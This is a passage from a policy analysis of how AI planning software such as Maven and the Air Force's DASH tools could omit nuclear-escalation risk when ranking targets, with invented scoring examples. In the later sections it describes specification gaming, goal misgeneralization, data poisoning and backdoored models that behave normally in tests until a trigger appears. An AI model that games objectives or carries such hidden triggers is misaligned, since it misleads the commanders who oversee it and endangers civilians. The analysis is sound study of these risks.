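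Informal judgement may still be a strong check. Richard and Peters (2024), in *Escalation*, complain that "escalatory" has become a synonym for "bad" among national security professionals and officers. Richard has seen how such officers think because he used to lead US Strategic Command, but the article is an argument, not a survey. If they are right, many staff already hesitate over escalatory options, perhaps too much, even when no procedure requires it.

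Developers can give planning software the no-strike list, the restrictions and the casualty limits because these exist as records. An officer might also hesitate over a transmitter because they remember what else it does, but the software won't have that knowledge unless someone has written it into the target folder or the commander's guidance. A program could therefore follow the published cycle exactly without ever checking for nuclear escalation.

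### RAND's advice to planners

*A Vocabulary of Escalation* (2024), a RAND report, finds that US Army doctrine and manuals give no focused guidance on escalation risks. It draws on four academic schools of thought to give staff officers terms for describing their options. These terms are a modest remedy, but they could help an officer turn a vague worry into a point that a commander can act on. An earlier RAND report, *Confronting Emergent Nuclear-Armed Regional Adversaries* by Morgan, Orletsky and Henry, similarly recommended that the Air Force revise its doctrine to better reflect escalation risks and teach air commanders how to manage them.

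*Denial Without Disaster* (Geist, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Air Force command that runs the US bomber force, gives more specific advice. It examines how the United States could adjust its conventional long-range strikes to make Chinese nuclear first use less likely once fighting has begun in a war over Taiwan in about 2030. It describes 17 possible pathways to Chinese first use. Three involve entanglement, and others begin with human error, a technical malfunction or China's fear of losing its nuclear arsenal unless it uses it.

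Their main conclusion for planners is that target selection is the "single most influential factor under U.S. control for managing escalation". They recommend preparing several sets of targets that would achieve similar military effects, because a president might authorise many strikes on the Chinese mainland, a few or none. For the transmitter, planners could prepare an alternative that leaves it standing and relies on hunting the attack submarines at sea. The staff would then have to weigh the risk of cutting the link against the risk of sinking a missile submarine by mistake.

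Geist and colleagues expect a trade-off between military usefulness, the survival of US forces and the management of escalation. They want the Air Force to have enough bombers to absorb the losses if leaders prioritise managing escalation. They also suggest that the bomber command consider setting up a centre of excellence for escalation management. The centre would be meant to bring escalation into peacetime decisions about forces, so it would not necessarily review target lists during a war.

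The study relies on strategic theory and historical cases because the United States and China have never fought a war while both had nuclear weapons. Expert judgement of the risk of nuclear use has also changed. *Reconsidering Attacks on Mainland China* quotes RAND's 2016 assessment that nuclear use was unlikely even in an intensely violent conventional war between the two countries. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report*, RAND's later researchers think the risk was low until the 2020s, while China still had only a limited nuclear capability. If a military had built the 2016 assessment into its planning software, someone would have had to notice that the assessment was out of date and replace it.

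### The doctrine of April 2026

The Department of Defense revised its targeting doctrine in September 2024 and again in April 2026, but has published neither version. Bloomberg News reviewed the latest one, which is unclassified, and reported that a new chapter on the future of targeting deals with AI. The document calls current practice "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions, and describes a future move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

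The passages that Bloomberg quotes do not specify which actions AI would initiate. Software that proposes the transmitter as a target is much less worrying than software that orders a missile to hit it, but even software that only proposes targets could weaken an escalation check. In the 2018 cycle, the commander must decide to ask for vetting. If software moved targets through the cycle by itself, a person who only monitored it would have to notice that nobody had asked for vetting.

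The document also warns that the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and that relying only on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but, according to Bloomberg, doesn't provide them. An appendix states that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking or proactive communications", and commanders remain responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

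The 2018 edition already urged commanders to automate the steps of the targeting cycle where possible, while maintaining "due diligence in analysis". The revision also adds material on reducing civilian harm, which the Joint Staff called a key update. Bloomberg mentions no similar addition on escalation, but a news report about AI could easily have left one out.

### Where the public record stops

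Much of the detail on US targeting is secret or restricted, including the instruction on sensitive targets, the standing rules of engagement, and ALSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), the services' shared manual for short-notice strikes. A 230-page targeting manual from 2016 appeared online, but officials weren't sure how it got there, according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online*. War plans are also secret. A plan for war with China could list nuclear-related sites that no one may strike without the president's approval, but the public doctrine neither requires nor rules out such a list.

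Britain and France have nuclear weapons and belong to NATO, whose targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, is public. The British government's website has a later edition. No comparable manual from China, Russia, India or Pakistan appears to be public. Outsiders therefore don't know whether a Russian officer who proposed a strike on a US early-warning radar would have to consult anyone about its nuclear role. They also don't know what checks Indian planners made before the strike on Nur Khan air base in May 2025.

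## What does AI planning software do, and who uses it?

AI planning software automates parts of the targeting cycle that staff officers otherwise do by hand. The best-documented example is Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir builds for the Department of Defense. It grew out of Project Maven, which the department founded in 2017 to help analysts who had more drone video than they could watch.

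### From sensor data to a ranked list

Maven first combines data from many sources on one map. US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, used 179 sources for its version in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The data include satellite images, drone video, radar readings, intercepted signals and written documents. Analysts previously had to consult several systems that did not exchange data, and sometimes worked from printouts.

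Image-recognition software then searches the video and satellite pictures for objects of military interest. It draws a yellow box around each one, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), Maven also generates targets by comparing public information with classified databases. These databases include those of the Defense Intelligence Agency, one of the agencies a commander may ask to vet a target.

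Once the user selects a target, Maven proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could attack it. In the department's public demonstrations, the user compares these options by time to strike, distance and fuel, then orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. CSIS mentions no comparison of how the enemy might respond, but the demonstrations may not show everything the software can do.

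Planning a day of air raids is much harder than assigning one aircraft to one target. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how US planners match each target to a weapon, each weapon to an aircraft, and each aircraft to a crew, escorts and refuelling tankers. They then write an air tasking order, which gives every mission its route, call sign and radio frequencies. The process takes 72 hours, and planners lock the target list 36 hours before the first aircraft takes off. Adding a target after that means taking aircraft from other missions, which then need replacements.

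Parcel companies solve a similar scheduling problem every day, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that algorithms like theirs could produce or revise an air plan in minutes. They are more doubtful that software could reliably choose weapons and plan individual missions. The software they describe is a proposal. The Air Force has some AI tools for air planning, but none appears to manage the whole cycle, and units keep much of the necessary data in their own spreadsheets and slides.

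A shared, current database would support escalation checks because staff who work from an outdated spreadsheet may attack a site that colleagues have since moved to the no-strike list. But the 72-hour cycle also gives an intelligence officer time to ask what else a radio transmitter is used for. A faster cycle would preserve that time only if commanders spent the saved hours on review.

### Each technique fails differently

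Finding targets usually depends on image classifiers. Developers train a classifier on labelled pictures until it can label new ones, such as a satellite image of a missile launcher. The classifier may fail when new pictures differ from those it was trained on. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a classifier trained on winter or European images of tanks that must then find tanks in a desert. A classifier can also report high confidence in a wrong label. Even if it labels a DF-26 launcher correctly, the label may leave out the launcher's possible nuclear role.

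Scheduling depends on optimisation algorithms, which search many possible plans for the one that best meets a stated goal within set limits. The goal might be to hit as many high-priority targets as possible, and one limit might be the number of tanker aircraft. An optimiser can work correctly and still produce a bad plan if its developers described the problem badly, and testing the mathematics would not reveal the mistake.

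Large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text, let officers question Maven in ordinary English and can summarise reports or draft options. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at one of the US intelligence agencies, told the journalist Katrina Manson that these models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. But according to an earlier study from CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that also published *Beyond Targeting*, language models may state false information confidently or invent justifications, and can make users more willing to accept a bad recommendation.

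Any software that predicts how an enemy will behave also has little data to draw on, because records of war are scarce. CSET argues that traditional intelligence analysis may be more useful in some cases because analysts understand the context better.

A single planning system may combine all three techniques, so an error in one can pass to the others. If a classifier labels a nuclear-capable bomber as a transport aircraft, the optimiser will schedule an attack on it as a transport aircraft, and the language model may write a clear and convincing summary of the plan.

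### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested planning tools in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams get about two weeks to write a tool for one part of battle management, and military staff then test it in simulated combat. In the first experiment, according to MilitarySpot, the tools had to work within constraints such as the rules of engagement, which also bind human planners.

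In the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment, held in Las Vegas in July 2025, six companies and one Air Force team wrote software to choose the best available weapon system for destroying a target that staff had already identified. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes repeated 45-minute simulations in which the software gave air battle managers a ranked list of options, often with reasons. The options included aircraft, Navy destroyers, Army missile-defence batteries, satellites and cyber operations. Because the scenario supplied the targets, the experiment did not test whether the software would recognise a target that was better left alone.

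Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that ran the experiment, said the tools produced 10 courses of action in about eight seconds. Staff using traditional methods produced three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software was about 400 times faster per option. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that the increase in speed was sixteen-fold. The two officers may have been measuring different parts of the work, but neither account explains the gap.

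Some of the tools' options would not have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports an example from the general, in which the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. Such a plan looks sensible to anyone who doesn't know the weather or the weapon. The general blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to include every factor and check.

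The Air Force's official account is more favourable. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software was about as accurate as the staff, and that one team could have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent with a single change to its algorithm. That is encouraging, because developers can fix an omission quickly once somebody finds it. An experienced officer can recognise the mistake when a plan relies on a weapon that can't see through cloud, but a plan that alarms an enemy's leaders may look like a success in a simulation that ends when the bomb hits.

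The DASH-3 experiment in September 2025 required complete courses of action, and Canadian and British staff took part alongside Americans. The problems included planning an air strike, redirecting aircraft whose base was damaged and protecting a Navy ship that had lost power, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. Evaluators judged 97 per cent of the best tool's options viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the options people produced. The tools took less than a minute, while people took about 19 minutes.

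Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the comparison needed several caveats. The organisers deliberately gave staff unfamiliar problems under time pressure, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified approximations of real weapons data. Both the people and the software received about 20 pages of briefing material, but the company behind the best tool had reformatted all of it so its software could use it. The 97 per cent figure applies only to that tool. Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

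The Air Force has not published a definition of "viable". According to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the tools considered risk, fuel, time, force mix and route. "Risk" could include the risk of nuclear escalation, but in that list it more naturally means danger to the mission or the crews. None of the published accounts of DASH-2 or DASH-3 mentions escalation as a criterion, although DefenseScoop lists risk to civilians among the factors an air battle manager considers. A well-planned attack on a transmitter that serves missile submarines could therefore have counted as viable.

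The result does not show that staff would have handled escalation better. Evaluators applied the same standard to staff and software, and there are no published figures on how often either flagged a risk of escalation. Testing the claim that software weakens an existing check requires that comparison. An experiment could provide it by hiding a few nuclear-related sites among ordinary targets and counting how often staff and software each flagged the risk.

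The 2026 experiments came closer to a full pipeline. In May the Air Force linked tools from different companies, so that one identified objects, another matched weapons to them and a third generated courses of action. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, an air battle manager said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could complete five or six in the same time with the software. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley reports that the organisers changed the rules of engagement during a scenario in July, but does not report how well the tools adapted. This is a useful test because a president's ban on certain targets would reach planners through the rules of engagement.

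### Maven in the war against Iran

Maven is already used in operations. CSIS reports that it had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and estimates that it now has about 80,000, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In exercises, about 20 soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the work of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By early 2026, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, every US combatant command had licences, including Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight a war against China. Having a licence does not show whether the command uses Maven to plan such a war, or which Chinese sites its database contains.

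The war that began on 28 February 2026 was Maven's largest known test. CSIS writes that the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) puts the total at 13,000 after a month. Officials have confirmed less. Admiral Cooper and a Central Command spokesman acknowledged that US forces used AI tools. But the Department of Defense and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

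Most of what is known about Maven's role in individual strikes comes from press reports. The Washington Post reported that it suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Guardian reported that it also recommended weapons based on stocks and past performance, and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. The Decoder summarises both reports. According to OODA Loop, the Post relied on three unnamed people familiar with the system. Neither summary mentions a similar assessment of escalation. Such an assessment would matter less against Iran than against a nuclear-armed enemy.

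Claude, a language model made by the US company Anthropic, has supplied Maven's language functions. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and its chief executive said in March 2026 that its products were integrated with Anthropic's. Claude's use in the war with Iran is less firmly established. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) attributed it to two unnamed sources and noted that the department had not explained how it was using the model. International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026) reports that Iran has since accused the United States of using both Maven and Claude, but an accusation from the other side in a war adds little evidence.

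Accounts of Claude's role also conflict. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* describes Maven as built on Claude. Defense One calls Claude an add-on, because the parts of Maven that combine data and assess damage predate large language models. It cites Shashank Joshi of The Economist, who says Claude does not recommend targets directly but helps coordinate the other parts of the system. Defense One's version fits Maven's history better. If it is correct, a study of how Claude reasons about escalation could not settle how Maven chooses targets. Anthropic and the department have since fallen out over the limits on Claude's use, and other companies' models may replace Claude.

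On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians were killed, including 120 children, while Defense One reports 175 dead in total. US officials have told several news organisations that the United States was involved. The school building had once been part of a neighbouring military base, and a preliminary US investigation found that it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change.

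The department has not released its findings, so it is still unclear how far Maven contributed to the mistake. But an outdated database entry seems to have gone uncorrected through every later step, including those carried out by people. The entry for a command post could be just as outdated if the post has taken on a nuclear role since analysts last studied it.

Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many potentially valuable targets as possible. In his view, they do not address whether more strikes bring strategic success. By July 2026 Cooper had reportedly told the White House that US forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets, and Iran was still fighting in November. Feldstein is judging the programme from outside, but his description matches the public demonstrations, which compare speed,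 distance and fuel. The people who set the objectives and approve the targets still decide whether a strike would serve the war's wider aims or provoke a nuclear response.

### Agents and the link to nuclear command

In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered that Maven become a permanent programme with its own place in the budget. He cited its importance to Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the project to connect the US military's conventional networks. The Defense Department requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in the 2027 budget.

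Maven's software is also starting to do more than answer one request at a time. According to CSIS, Palantir already offers users a tool for building AI assistants, and in a March 2026 demonstration it fed drone detections to an AI agent (a program that carries out a series of tasks towards a goal), which recommended possible next steps. In June 2026 the department announced a network of such agents. How much this changes an escalation check depends on what the agents may do between human approvals. An agent that collects intelligence reports about a transmitter could help the staff officer who has to assess it, but if the agent also selected the weapon and drafted the order, the officer would be left with a finished plan to accept or reject.

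Klare and Liang noted that the department also wants to integrate this network with US NC3. If it does, Maven may exchange data with systems that serve US nuclear forces, and an enemy that attacked the conventional network to stop US air raids might damage part of the nuclear one.

The integration may be a long way off. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that the department still had no framework to guide the conventional project and had not set concrete goals for tracking its progress. CSIS considers the full network unfinished.

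### Other countries

Israel is the best-known user outside the United States. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) discusses press investigations of two systems, Gospel and Lavender, that Israeli forces reportedly used to identify bombing targets in Gaza. An unnamed source said that automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Lavender reportedly made errors in about 10 per cent of cases, such as marking people only loosely connected to militant groups. These reports suggest how quickly software can enlarge a target list, but Israel's enemy in Gaza has no nuclear weapons or NC3.

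Ukraine uses a system called Delta in its war against Russia, which has nuclear weapons. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco place Delta in the same broad category as Maven and the Israeli systems, all of which draw on intelligence from many sources to support military decisions, usually about targets. They do not connect Delta with the Ukrainian attacks on Russian early-warning radars or bombers. They also report that China is experimenting with decision-support systems at the tactical and strategic levels. Experiments are weaker evidence of use than wartime operations, and they do not show whether Chinese software would treat a US early-warning satellite differently from any other satellite. Their examples do not include Russia, but that is not evidence that Russia lacks such software.

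The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan could be an important case. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that officials of Rhombus Power, a US firm with a $200 million Air Force contract, told Politico that their AI software had helped to calm a flare-up between the two countries. They said it identified activity at Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken for nuclear escalation.

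This is the company's own account of its product, and The New Republic repeats it without a date, so the flare-up may not be the one in May 2025. The claim is also about how someone interpreted Pakistan's behaviour, not how India chose its targets, so it does not show that Indian planners used AI decision support before they struck Nur Khan air base. If they did, the strike would be a rare example of such software helping one nuclear-armed state attack another.

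## How can planning software leave escalation out?

Software that recommends targets usually scores them, and the score can omit or understate the risk of nuclear escalation for several reasons. Developers may never have included the risk, or may have given it too little weight. The database may record a target's nuclear role wrongly. A score that adds up values for individual targets may miss a danger that comes from hitting several of them. Software that learns from data has no real case of nuclear escalation to learn from, and an enemy may have tampered with the data. These failures need different remedies, and some of them don't show on the user's screen.

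An invented example helps to tell them apart. A staff has enough aircraft to strike three of six targets. Each target has a military value and an escalation score, which represents the nuclear risk that striking it would add. No real staff could measure that risk so precisely.

| Target | Military value | Escalation cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shared command bunker | 9 | 20 |
| Missile garrison | 8 | 15 |
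| Radar | 7 | 1 |
| Airfield | 6 | 1 |
| Depot | 4 | 0 |
| Bridge | 3 | 0 |

The bunker directs both conventional and nuclear forces, and the garrison houses missiles that can carry either kind of warhead.

### No escalation term in the objective

The objective is the formula that an optimiser uses to score plans. If the objective counts only military value, software that is working correctly will pick the bunker, the garrison and the radar. Their total value is 24 and their escalation cost is 36, the highest possible for any three of these targets. The bunker is valuable because so much depends on it, which is also why losing it would alarm the enemy.

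Published formulas for matching weapons to targets, which researchers call "weapon-target assignment", look much the same. According to *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026), the founding work aimed to minimise the expected value of the enemy targets that survive. The standard version, which appears in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026), multiplies each target's value by the probability that the assigned weapons destroy it, then adds up the results. For example, a target worth 9 contributes 7.2 if one missile has an 80 per cent chance of destroying it. A second missile with the same chance raises the probability to 96 per cent and the contribution to 8.64.

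Some versions have a second objective. The version in *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) minimises both the surviving targets and the weapons used. None of these formulas has a term for how the enemy would react.

That is reasonable for many uses. A commander who is protecting a power station from incoming drones has little reason to worry that shooting them down will start a nuclear war. But developers who borrowed the formula to plan air raids on a nuclear-armed state would have to add the missing term. Public accounts of Maven do not give the formula it uses to rank targets, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes that term.

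*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an experimental planner from the US Army's research laboratory. A language model drafted plans for an attack across a river, which the researchers simulated in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. A plan gained 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit it neutralised. It lost 10 points for each unit that retreated over a bridge and each friendly unit destroyed. The score left out escalation, which did no harm because the game had no nuclear-armed enemy. A commander could have raised escalation in written feedback to the program, but the feedback in the experiment concerned only which units should attack which targets.

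In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that such software may keep recommending escalatory options because it optimises tactics without enough regard for strategic and political consequences. Even in their imagined case of normal use, the system estimates collateral damage and minimises the risk to civilians and friendly forces, but there is no step for estimating how the enemy would respond.

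### A weight set too low

Suppose the developers subtract an escalation penalty from military value. The software now picks the radar, the airfield and the depot, which have a combined military value of 17 and a combined penalty of 2. The staff give up 7 points of military value and reduce the escalation penalty by 34 points.

This result assumes that one point of escalation cost cancels one point of military value. Developers could give escalation cost a different weight. With a weight of 0.1, for example, the bunker's escalation cost of 20 would take only 2 points off its score.

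| Weight on escalation cost | Targets chosen | Military value | Escalation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bunker, garrison, radar | 24 | 36 |
| 0.1 | Bunker, garrison, radar | 24 | 36 |
| 0.15 | Bunker, radar, airfield | 22 | 22 |
| 0.25 | Garrison, radar, airfield | 21 | 17 |
| 1 | Radar, airfield, depot | 17 | 2 |

At a weight of 0.1, the software includes escalation in its calculations, but this doesn't change which plan it recommends. An official who asked whether the software accounts for escalation would still be told, truthfully, that it does.

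Choosing the weight is hard because there is little evidence. One way to set an escalation cost is to multiply the probability of nuclear use by the harm it would do. If experts put the probability at 1 in 1,000 when it is 1 in 100, every cost in the database will be a tenth of what it should be. That has the same effect as a weight of 0.1, so the software again selects the most dangerous plan.

Some software learns what counts as a good plan from people's ratings, so nobody writes down a weight for escalation. If the officers who rate practice plans rarely mark one down for escalation, the software will learn to give escalation little weight. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a similar failure, called specification gaming, in which trainers unintentionally reward a slightly wrong objective. In their example, the software learns to prefer low-value targets that are easy to confirm over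 more important ones.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which a small error of this kind has a large effect. A program can pursue a final goal that brings a large reward, or stay at an intermediate step that is useful only for reaching that goal. If the developers mistakenly credit the intermediate step with a twentieth of the final reward, the best-scoring policy is to stay there forever, because the program can collect the small reward repeatedly, whereas a very long wait follows the final goal. In a war, destroying radars is a means to an acceptable peace. Software that earned credit for each radar destroyed might keep recommending strikes on radars after they had stopped helping to bring about that peace. The parallel is loose, though, because a staff can't earn credit for the same radar repeatedly unless the enemy keeps repairing it.

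### A wrong or missing label

Suppose the weight is 1, but an analyst has recorded the garrison's escalation penalty as 0, perhaps because it held only conventional missiles when someone last studied it. The software picks the garrison, the radar and the airfield, with a value of 21. The screen shows a military value 4 points higher than the safe plan's and the same escalation penalty of 2, although the ​true penalty for this plan is 17.

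With the wrong record, the screen shows an officer nothing to object to. A weight of 0.25 led to the same three targets, but the screen would have shown a cost of 17, and an alert officer could have objected.

Correct code does not cure a wrong record. A more powerful optimiser would make the same choice, only faster.

Optimisation also makes some errors more dangerous than others. If the analyst had wrongly given the depot an escalation score of 15, the software would have chosen the bridge instead. The staff would have lost 1 point of military value, and the plan's escalation score would still have been 2. A record that overstates the danger of striking a target tends to keep that target out of the plan, while one that understates the danger makes the software more likely to choose it. Errors that understate the danger will therefore tend to be more common in the plan than in the database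 as a whole.

Commanders can avoid the weighting problem by banning certain targets outright. If the bunker and the garrison are banned, the software picks the radar, the airfield and the depot even when its formula ignores escalation. But a ban doesn't solve the labelling problem, because somebody has to know what the garrison does in order to ban it. If only the bunker is banned, the same formula picks the garrison, the radar and the airfield, with a true cost of 17.

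A blank entry for escalation risk can do as much damage as a wrong one. If the software treats a blank as zero risk, every site that nobody has studied looks safe to strike. Developers could make it treat those sites as dangerous, but that would block strikes on many ordinary targets until analysts had checked them, and commanders might switch the rule off during a war.

SIPRI notes that Russia's Iskander and China's DF-26 missiles may carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. A database that only lets analysts mark a target as nuclear or not nuclear cannot record that it may be either.

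Other roles are hard to see from outside. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* predicts that states at war will attack each other's battle networks selectively, and warns that blinding a nuclear-armed enemy could set off a "dead hand", a fast, automated launch system like the one the Soviet Union developed. To choose targets safely, planners would need intelligence on how the rival uses AI at every level of its forces. Satellite pictures of a building do not show what the software inside it does. Even visible changes can go unrecorded, as apparently happened with the school in Minab.

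### Strikes that are dangerous only in combination

In all these versions of the example, the software finds a plan's escalation cost by adding up the costs of its targets. Many published methods make the same simplification. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), which deals with defensive interceptors, lists as an explicit assumption that each pairing of weapon and target is scored separately. The simplification keeps the problem manageable. Weapon-target assignment is already NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

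But the sum can be wrong even if every record is accurate. Suppose that in the safe plan, the radar also helps warn of aircraft approaching the enemy's missile bases, the airfield also houses its few nuclear-capable bombers, and the depot also holds fuel for its mobile missile launchers. The enemy could tolerate any one of these losses alone because the rest of its nuclear force would still work, so the individual scores of 1, 1 and 0 are accurate.

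If strikes destroy all three targets on the same night, the enemy loses much of its warning and its bombers, and its launchers will soon be unable to move. Its leaders could reasonably conclude that a disarming attack has begun. Talmadge worries about a larger campaign of this kind. Suppose the true escalation score for the combination is 25. The software would still show 2.

Correcting the plan is easy once somebody has noticed the combination. If developers add a penalty of 23 for hitting all three targets, the software replaces the depot with the bridge, and the plan loses only one point of military value. Noticing the combination is harder, because a list of 1,000 targets, about as many as US forces hit on the first day of the war with Iran, contains 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible groups of three, far more than analysts could score by hand.

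Developers could instead write rules about the functions that sites serve. For example, a rule might limit a plan to cutting at most one of the three links through which an enemy commands its submarines. The program can then check every combination of targets automatically, but only if the database records which sites provide those links.

Spreading strikes over several days can also hide the pattern. If forces hit the radar on Monday, the airfield on Tuesday and the depot on Wednesday, a program that scores each day's plan separately will show escalation penalties of 1, 1 and 0. The enemy's leaders, however, will add up their losses since the war began. To do the same, the software would need a running record of the enemy's losses, including those that other units and allies inflicted.

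### Training data without nuclear escalation

Software can also learn from past cases how an enemy is likely to react to a strike. But no recorded conventional attack on nuclear forces has led to nuclear use, so a program that learned only from real cases would rate such strikes as safe.

Developers can fill the gap with synthetic data generated by simulation. In their Arms Control Association brief, Klare and Liang doubt that such data are suitable for training algorithms associated with nuclear systems. In their hypothetical example, early-warning software trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks may come to rely on warning signs that mean nothing in practice, and then mistake a conventional strike for the prelude to a nuclear one. They call this overfitting, which means that the program learns patterns in its training data that do not hold in the real world.

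In Klare and Liang's defence example, the error makes the software overestimate the threat, but in strike planning the same weakness could make it underestimate the risk of escalation. Suppose that in every simulated war, the missile launchers that provoke a nuclear response when struck happen to stand in forests. The software may learn to associate the danger with forests and rate a strike on a launcher in a desert as safe.

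Software can also learn a false lesson from a simulation without overfitting. If the simulation's programmers assumed that the enemy escalates only after losing launchers, the software will correctly learn that attacking radars and transmitters doesn't cause escalation in the simulation. Running another 100,000 simulated wars would not help, because each one would repeat the assumption. Developers normally test a program on cases they kept out of its training, which can expose a pattern the program has memorised, but not a false assumption built into every case.

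Real data can mislead in a similar way when the enemy changes. Rosen and Anderson-Samways use the term "goal misgeneralization" for a correct goal that carries over badly to new conditions. In their example, developers reward software for following existing doctrine, and it then performs poorly against an enemy with irregular tactics. Records from the war with Iran could cause the same problem. Destroying command bunkers early may have been a good rule there, but a program that applied it to China would choose the targets with the greatest risk of escalation.

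Developers can avoid the shortage of data by having experts set the penalties for escalation by hand, as in the example, instead of training the software to learn them. The plan then depends on whether the experts have chosen the right weights and labels.

### Data poisoning

An enemy could also use data poisoning, which means secretly altering a dataset so that software trained on it gives wrong results. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that the resulting errors may be subtle and hard to detect. They also describe tampered models that behave normally in tests and go wrong only when a particular trigger appears. They report that researchers have seen failures like these in experiments with advanced AI models, but they give no example from a military planning system.

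An enemy may have little reason to use poisoning to make a planner overlook escalation. A state normally wants its opponent to leave its nuclear forces alone, so it gains little by disguising a nuclear site as an ordinary military one. It has more reason to hide its military sites altogether, or to make the opponent waste weapons. Poisoning could still weaken the escalation check as a side effect, for example by making the software worse at telling one type of launcher from another. Klare and Liang add that a state that trusts its own poisoning attack too much may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

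### What optimisation does to whatever the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about incomplete objectives. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world, called attributes, and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so the person can't have more of everything. The person leaves the work to a machine but gives it an objective that covers only some of the attributes.

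Under their first theorem, if the machine's work settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible level. To see why, suppose a missing attribute were still above its minimum. The machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources on an attribute in the objective, and raise its score, so it would not yet have reached a final state.

This may do no harm if the minimum is tolerable. The second theorem covers the case where it isn't. For any level of wellbeing, however low, full optimisation will leave the person at or below that level if a missing attribute can fall far enough. This holds for any optimisation method and any incomplete objective that rewards more of each attribute it covers.

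The main condition is that, for every level of wellbeing, the set of possible states at least that good must be "compact". Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. Diminishing returns, together with some technical assumptions, guarantee this.

To apply the model to strike planning, let the damage to the enemy's conventional forces be the attribute that counts. The missing attribute is the confidence of the enemy's leaders that their nuclear forces will survive. The invented example seems to fit, since the software without an escalation term found a plan with the highest possible escalation cost. But several assumptions behind the theorems fail for a finite list of targets:

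- **Small adjustments.** The proofs rely on tiny trades between attributes. A staff choosing three targets from six has only 20 possible plans, and it can't strike a bunker slightly less.
- **A guaranteed trade-off.** In the model, lowering the missing attribute always frees resources for something that counts. On a target list, that depends on the numbers. If the bunker and the garrison were worth only 2 points each, the software would leave both alone and choose the safe plan by luck.
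- **A deep enough floor.** The second theorem needs a missing attribute that can fall very far. In the example, no three-target plan costs more than 36, and striking all six costs 37.
- **Optimisation without a stopping point.** The machine in the model keeps going until it can improve its score no further. The staff stop at three targets because they have no more aircraft.

The theorems therefore explain why leaving out escalation is unlikely to be harmless in the cases that matter here, though they do not prove that real planning software will produce dangerous plans. Entanglement tends to create a trade-off between military value and escalation risk where a target list might otherwise have none, because a command post that serves both conventional and nuclear forces is usually worth more to an attacker than one that serves a single force. The example would also be closer to the model if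 the staff had more aircraft. With enough for all six targets, software without an escalation term would recommend hitting all six, since each adds military value. Software that subtracted an escalation term with a weight of 1 would recommend only four.

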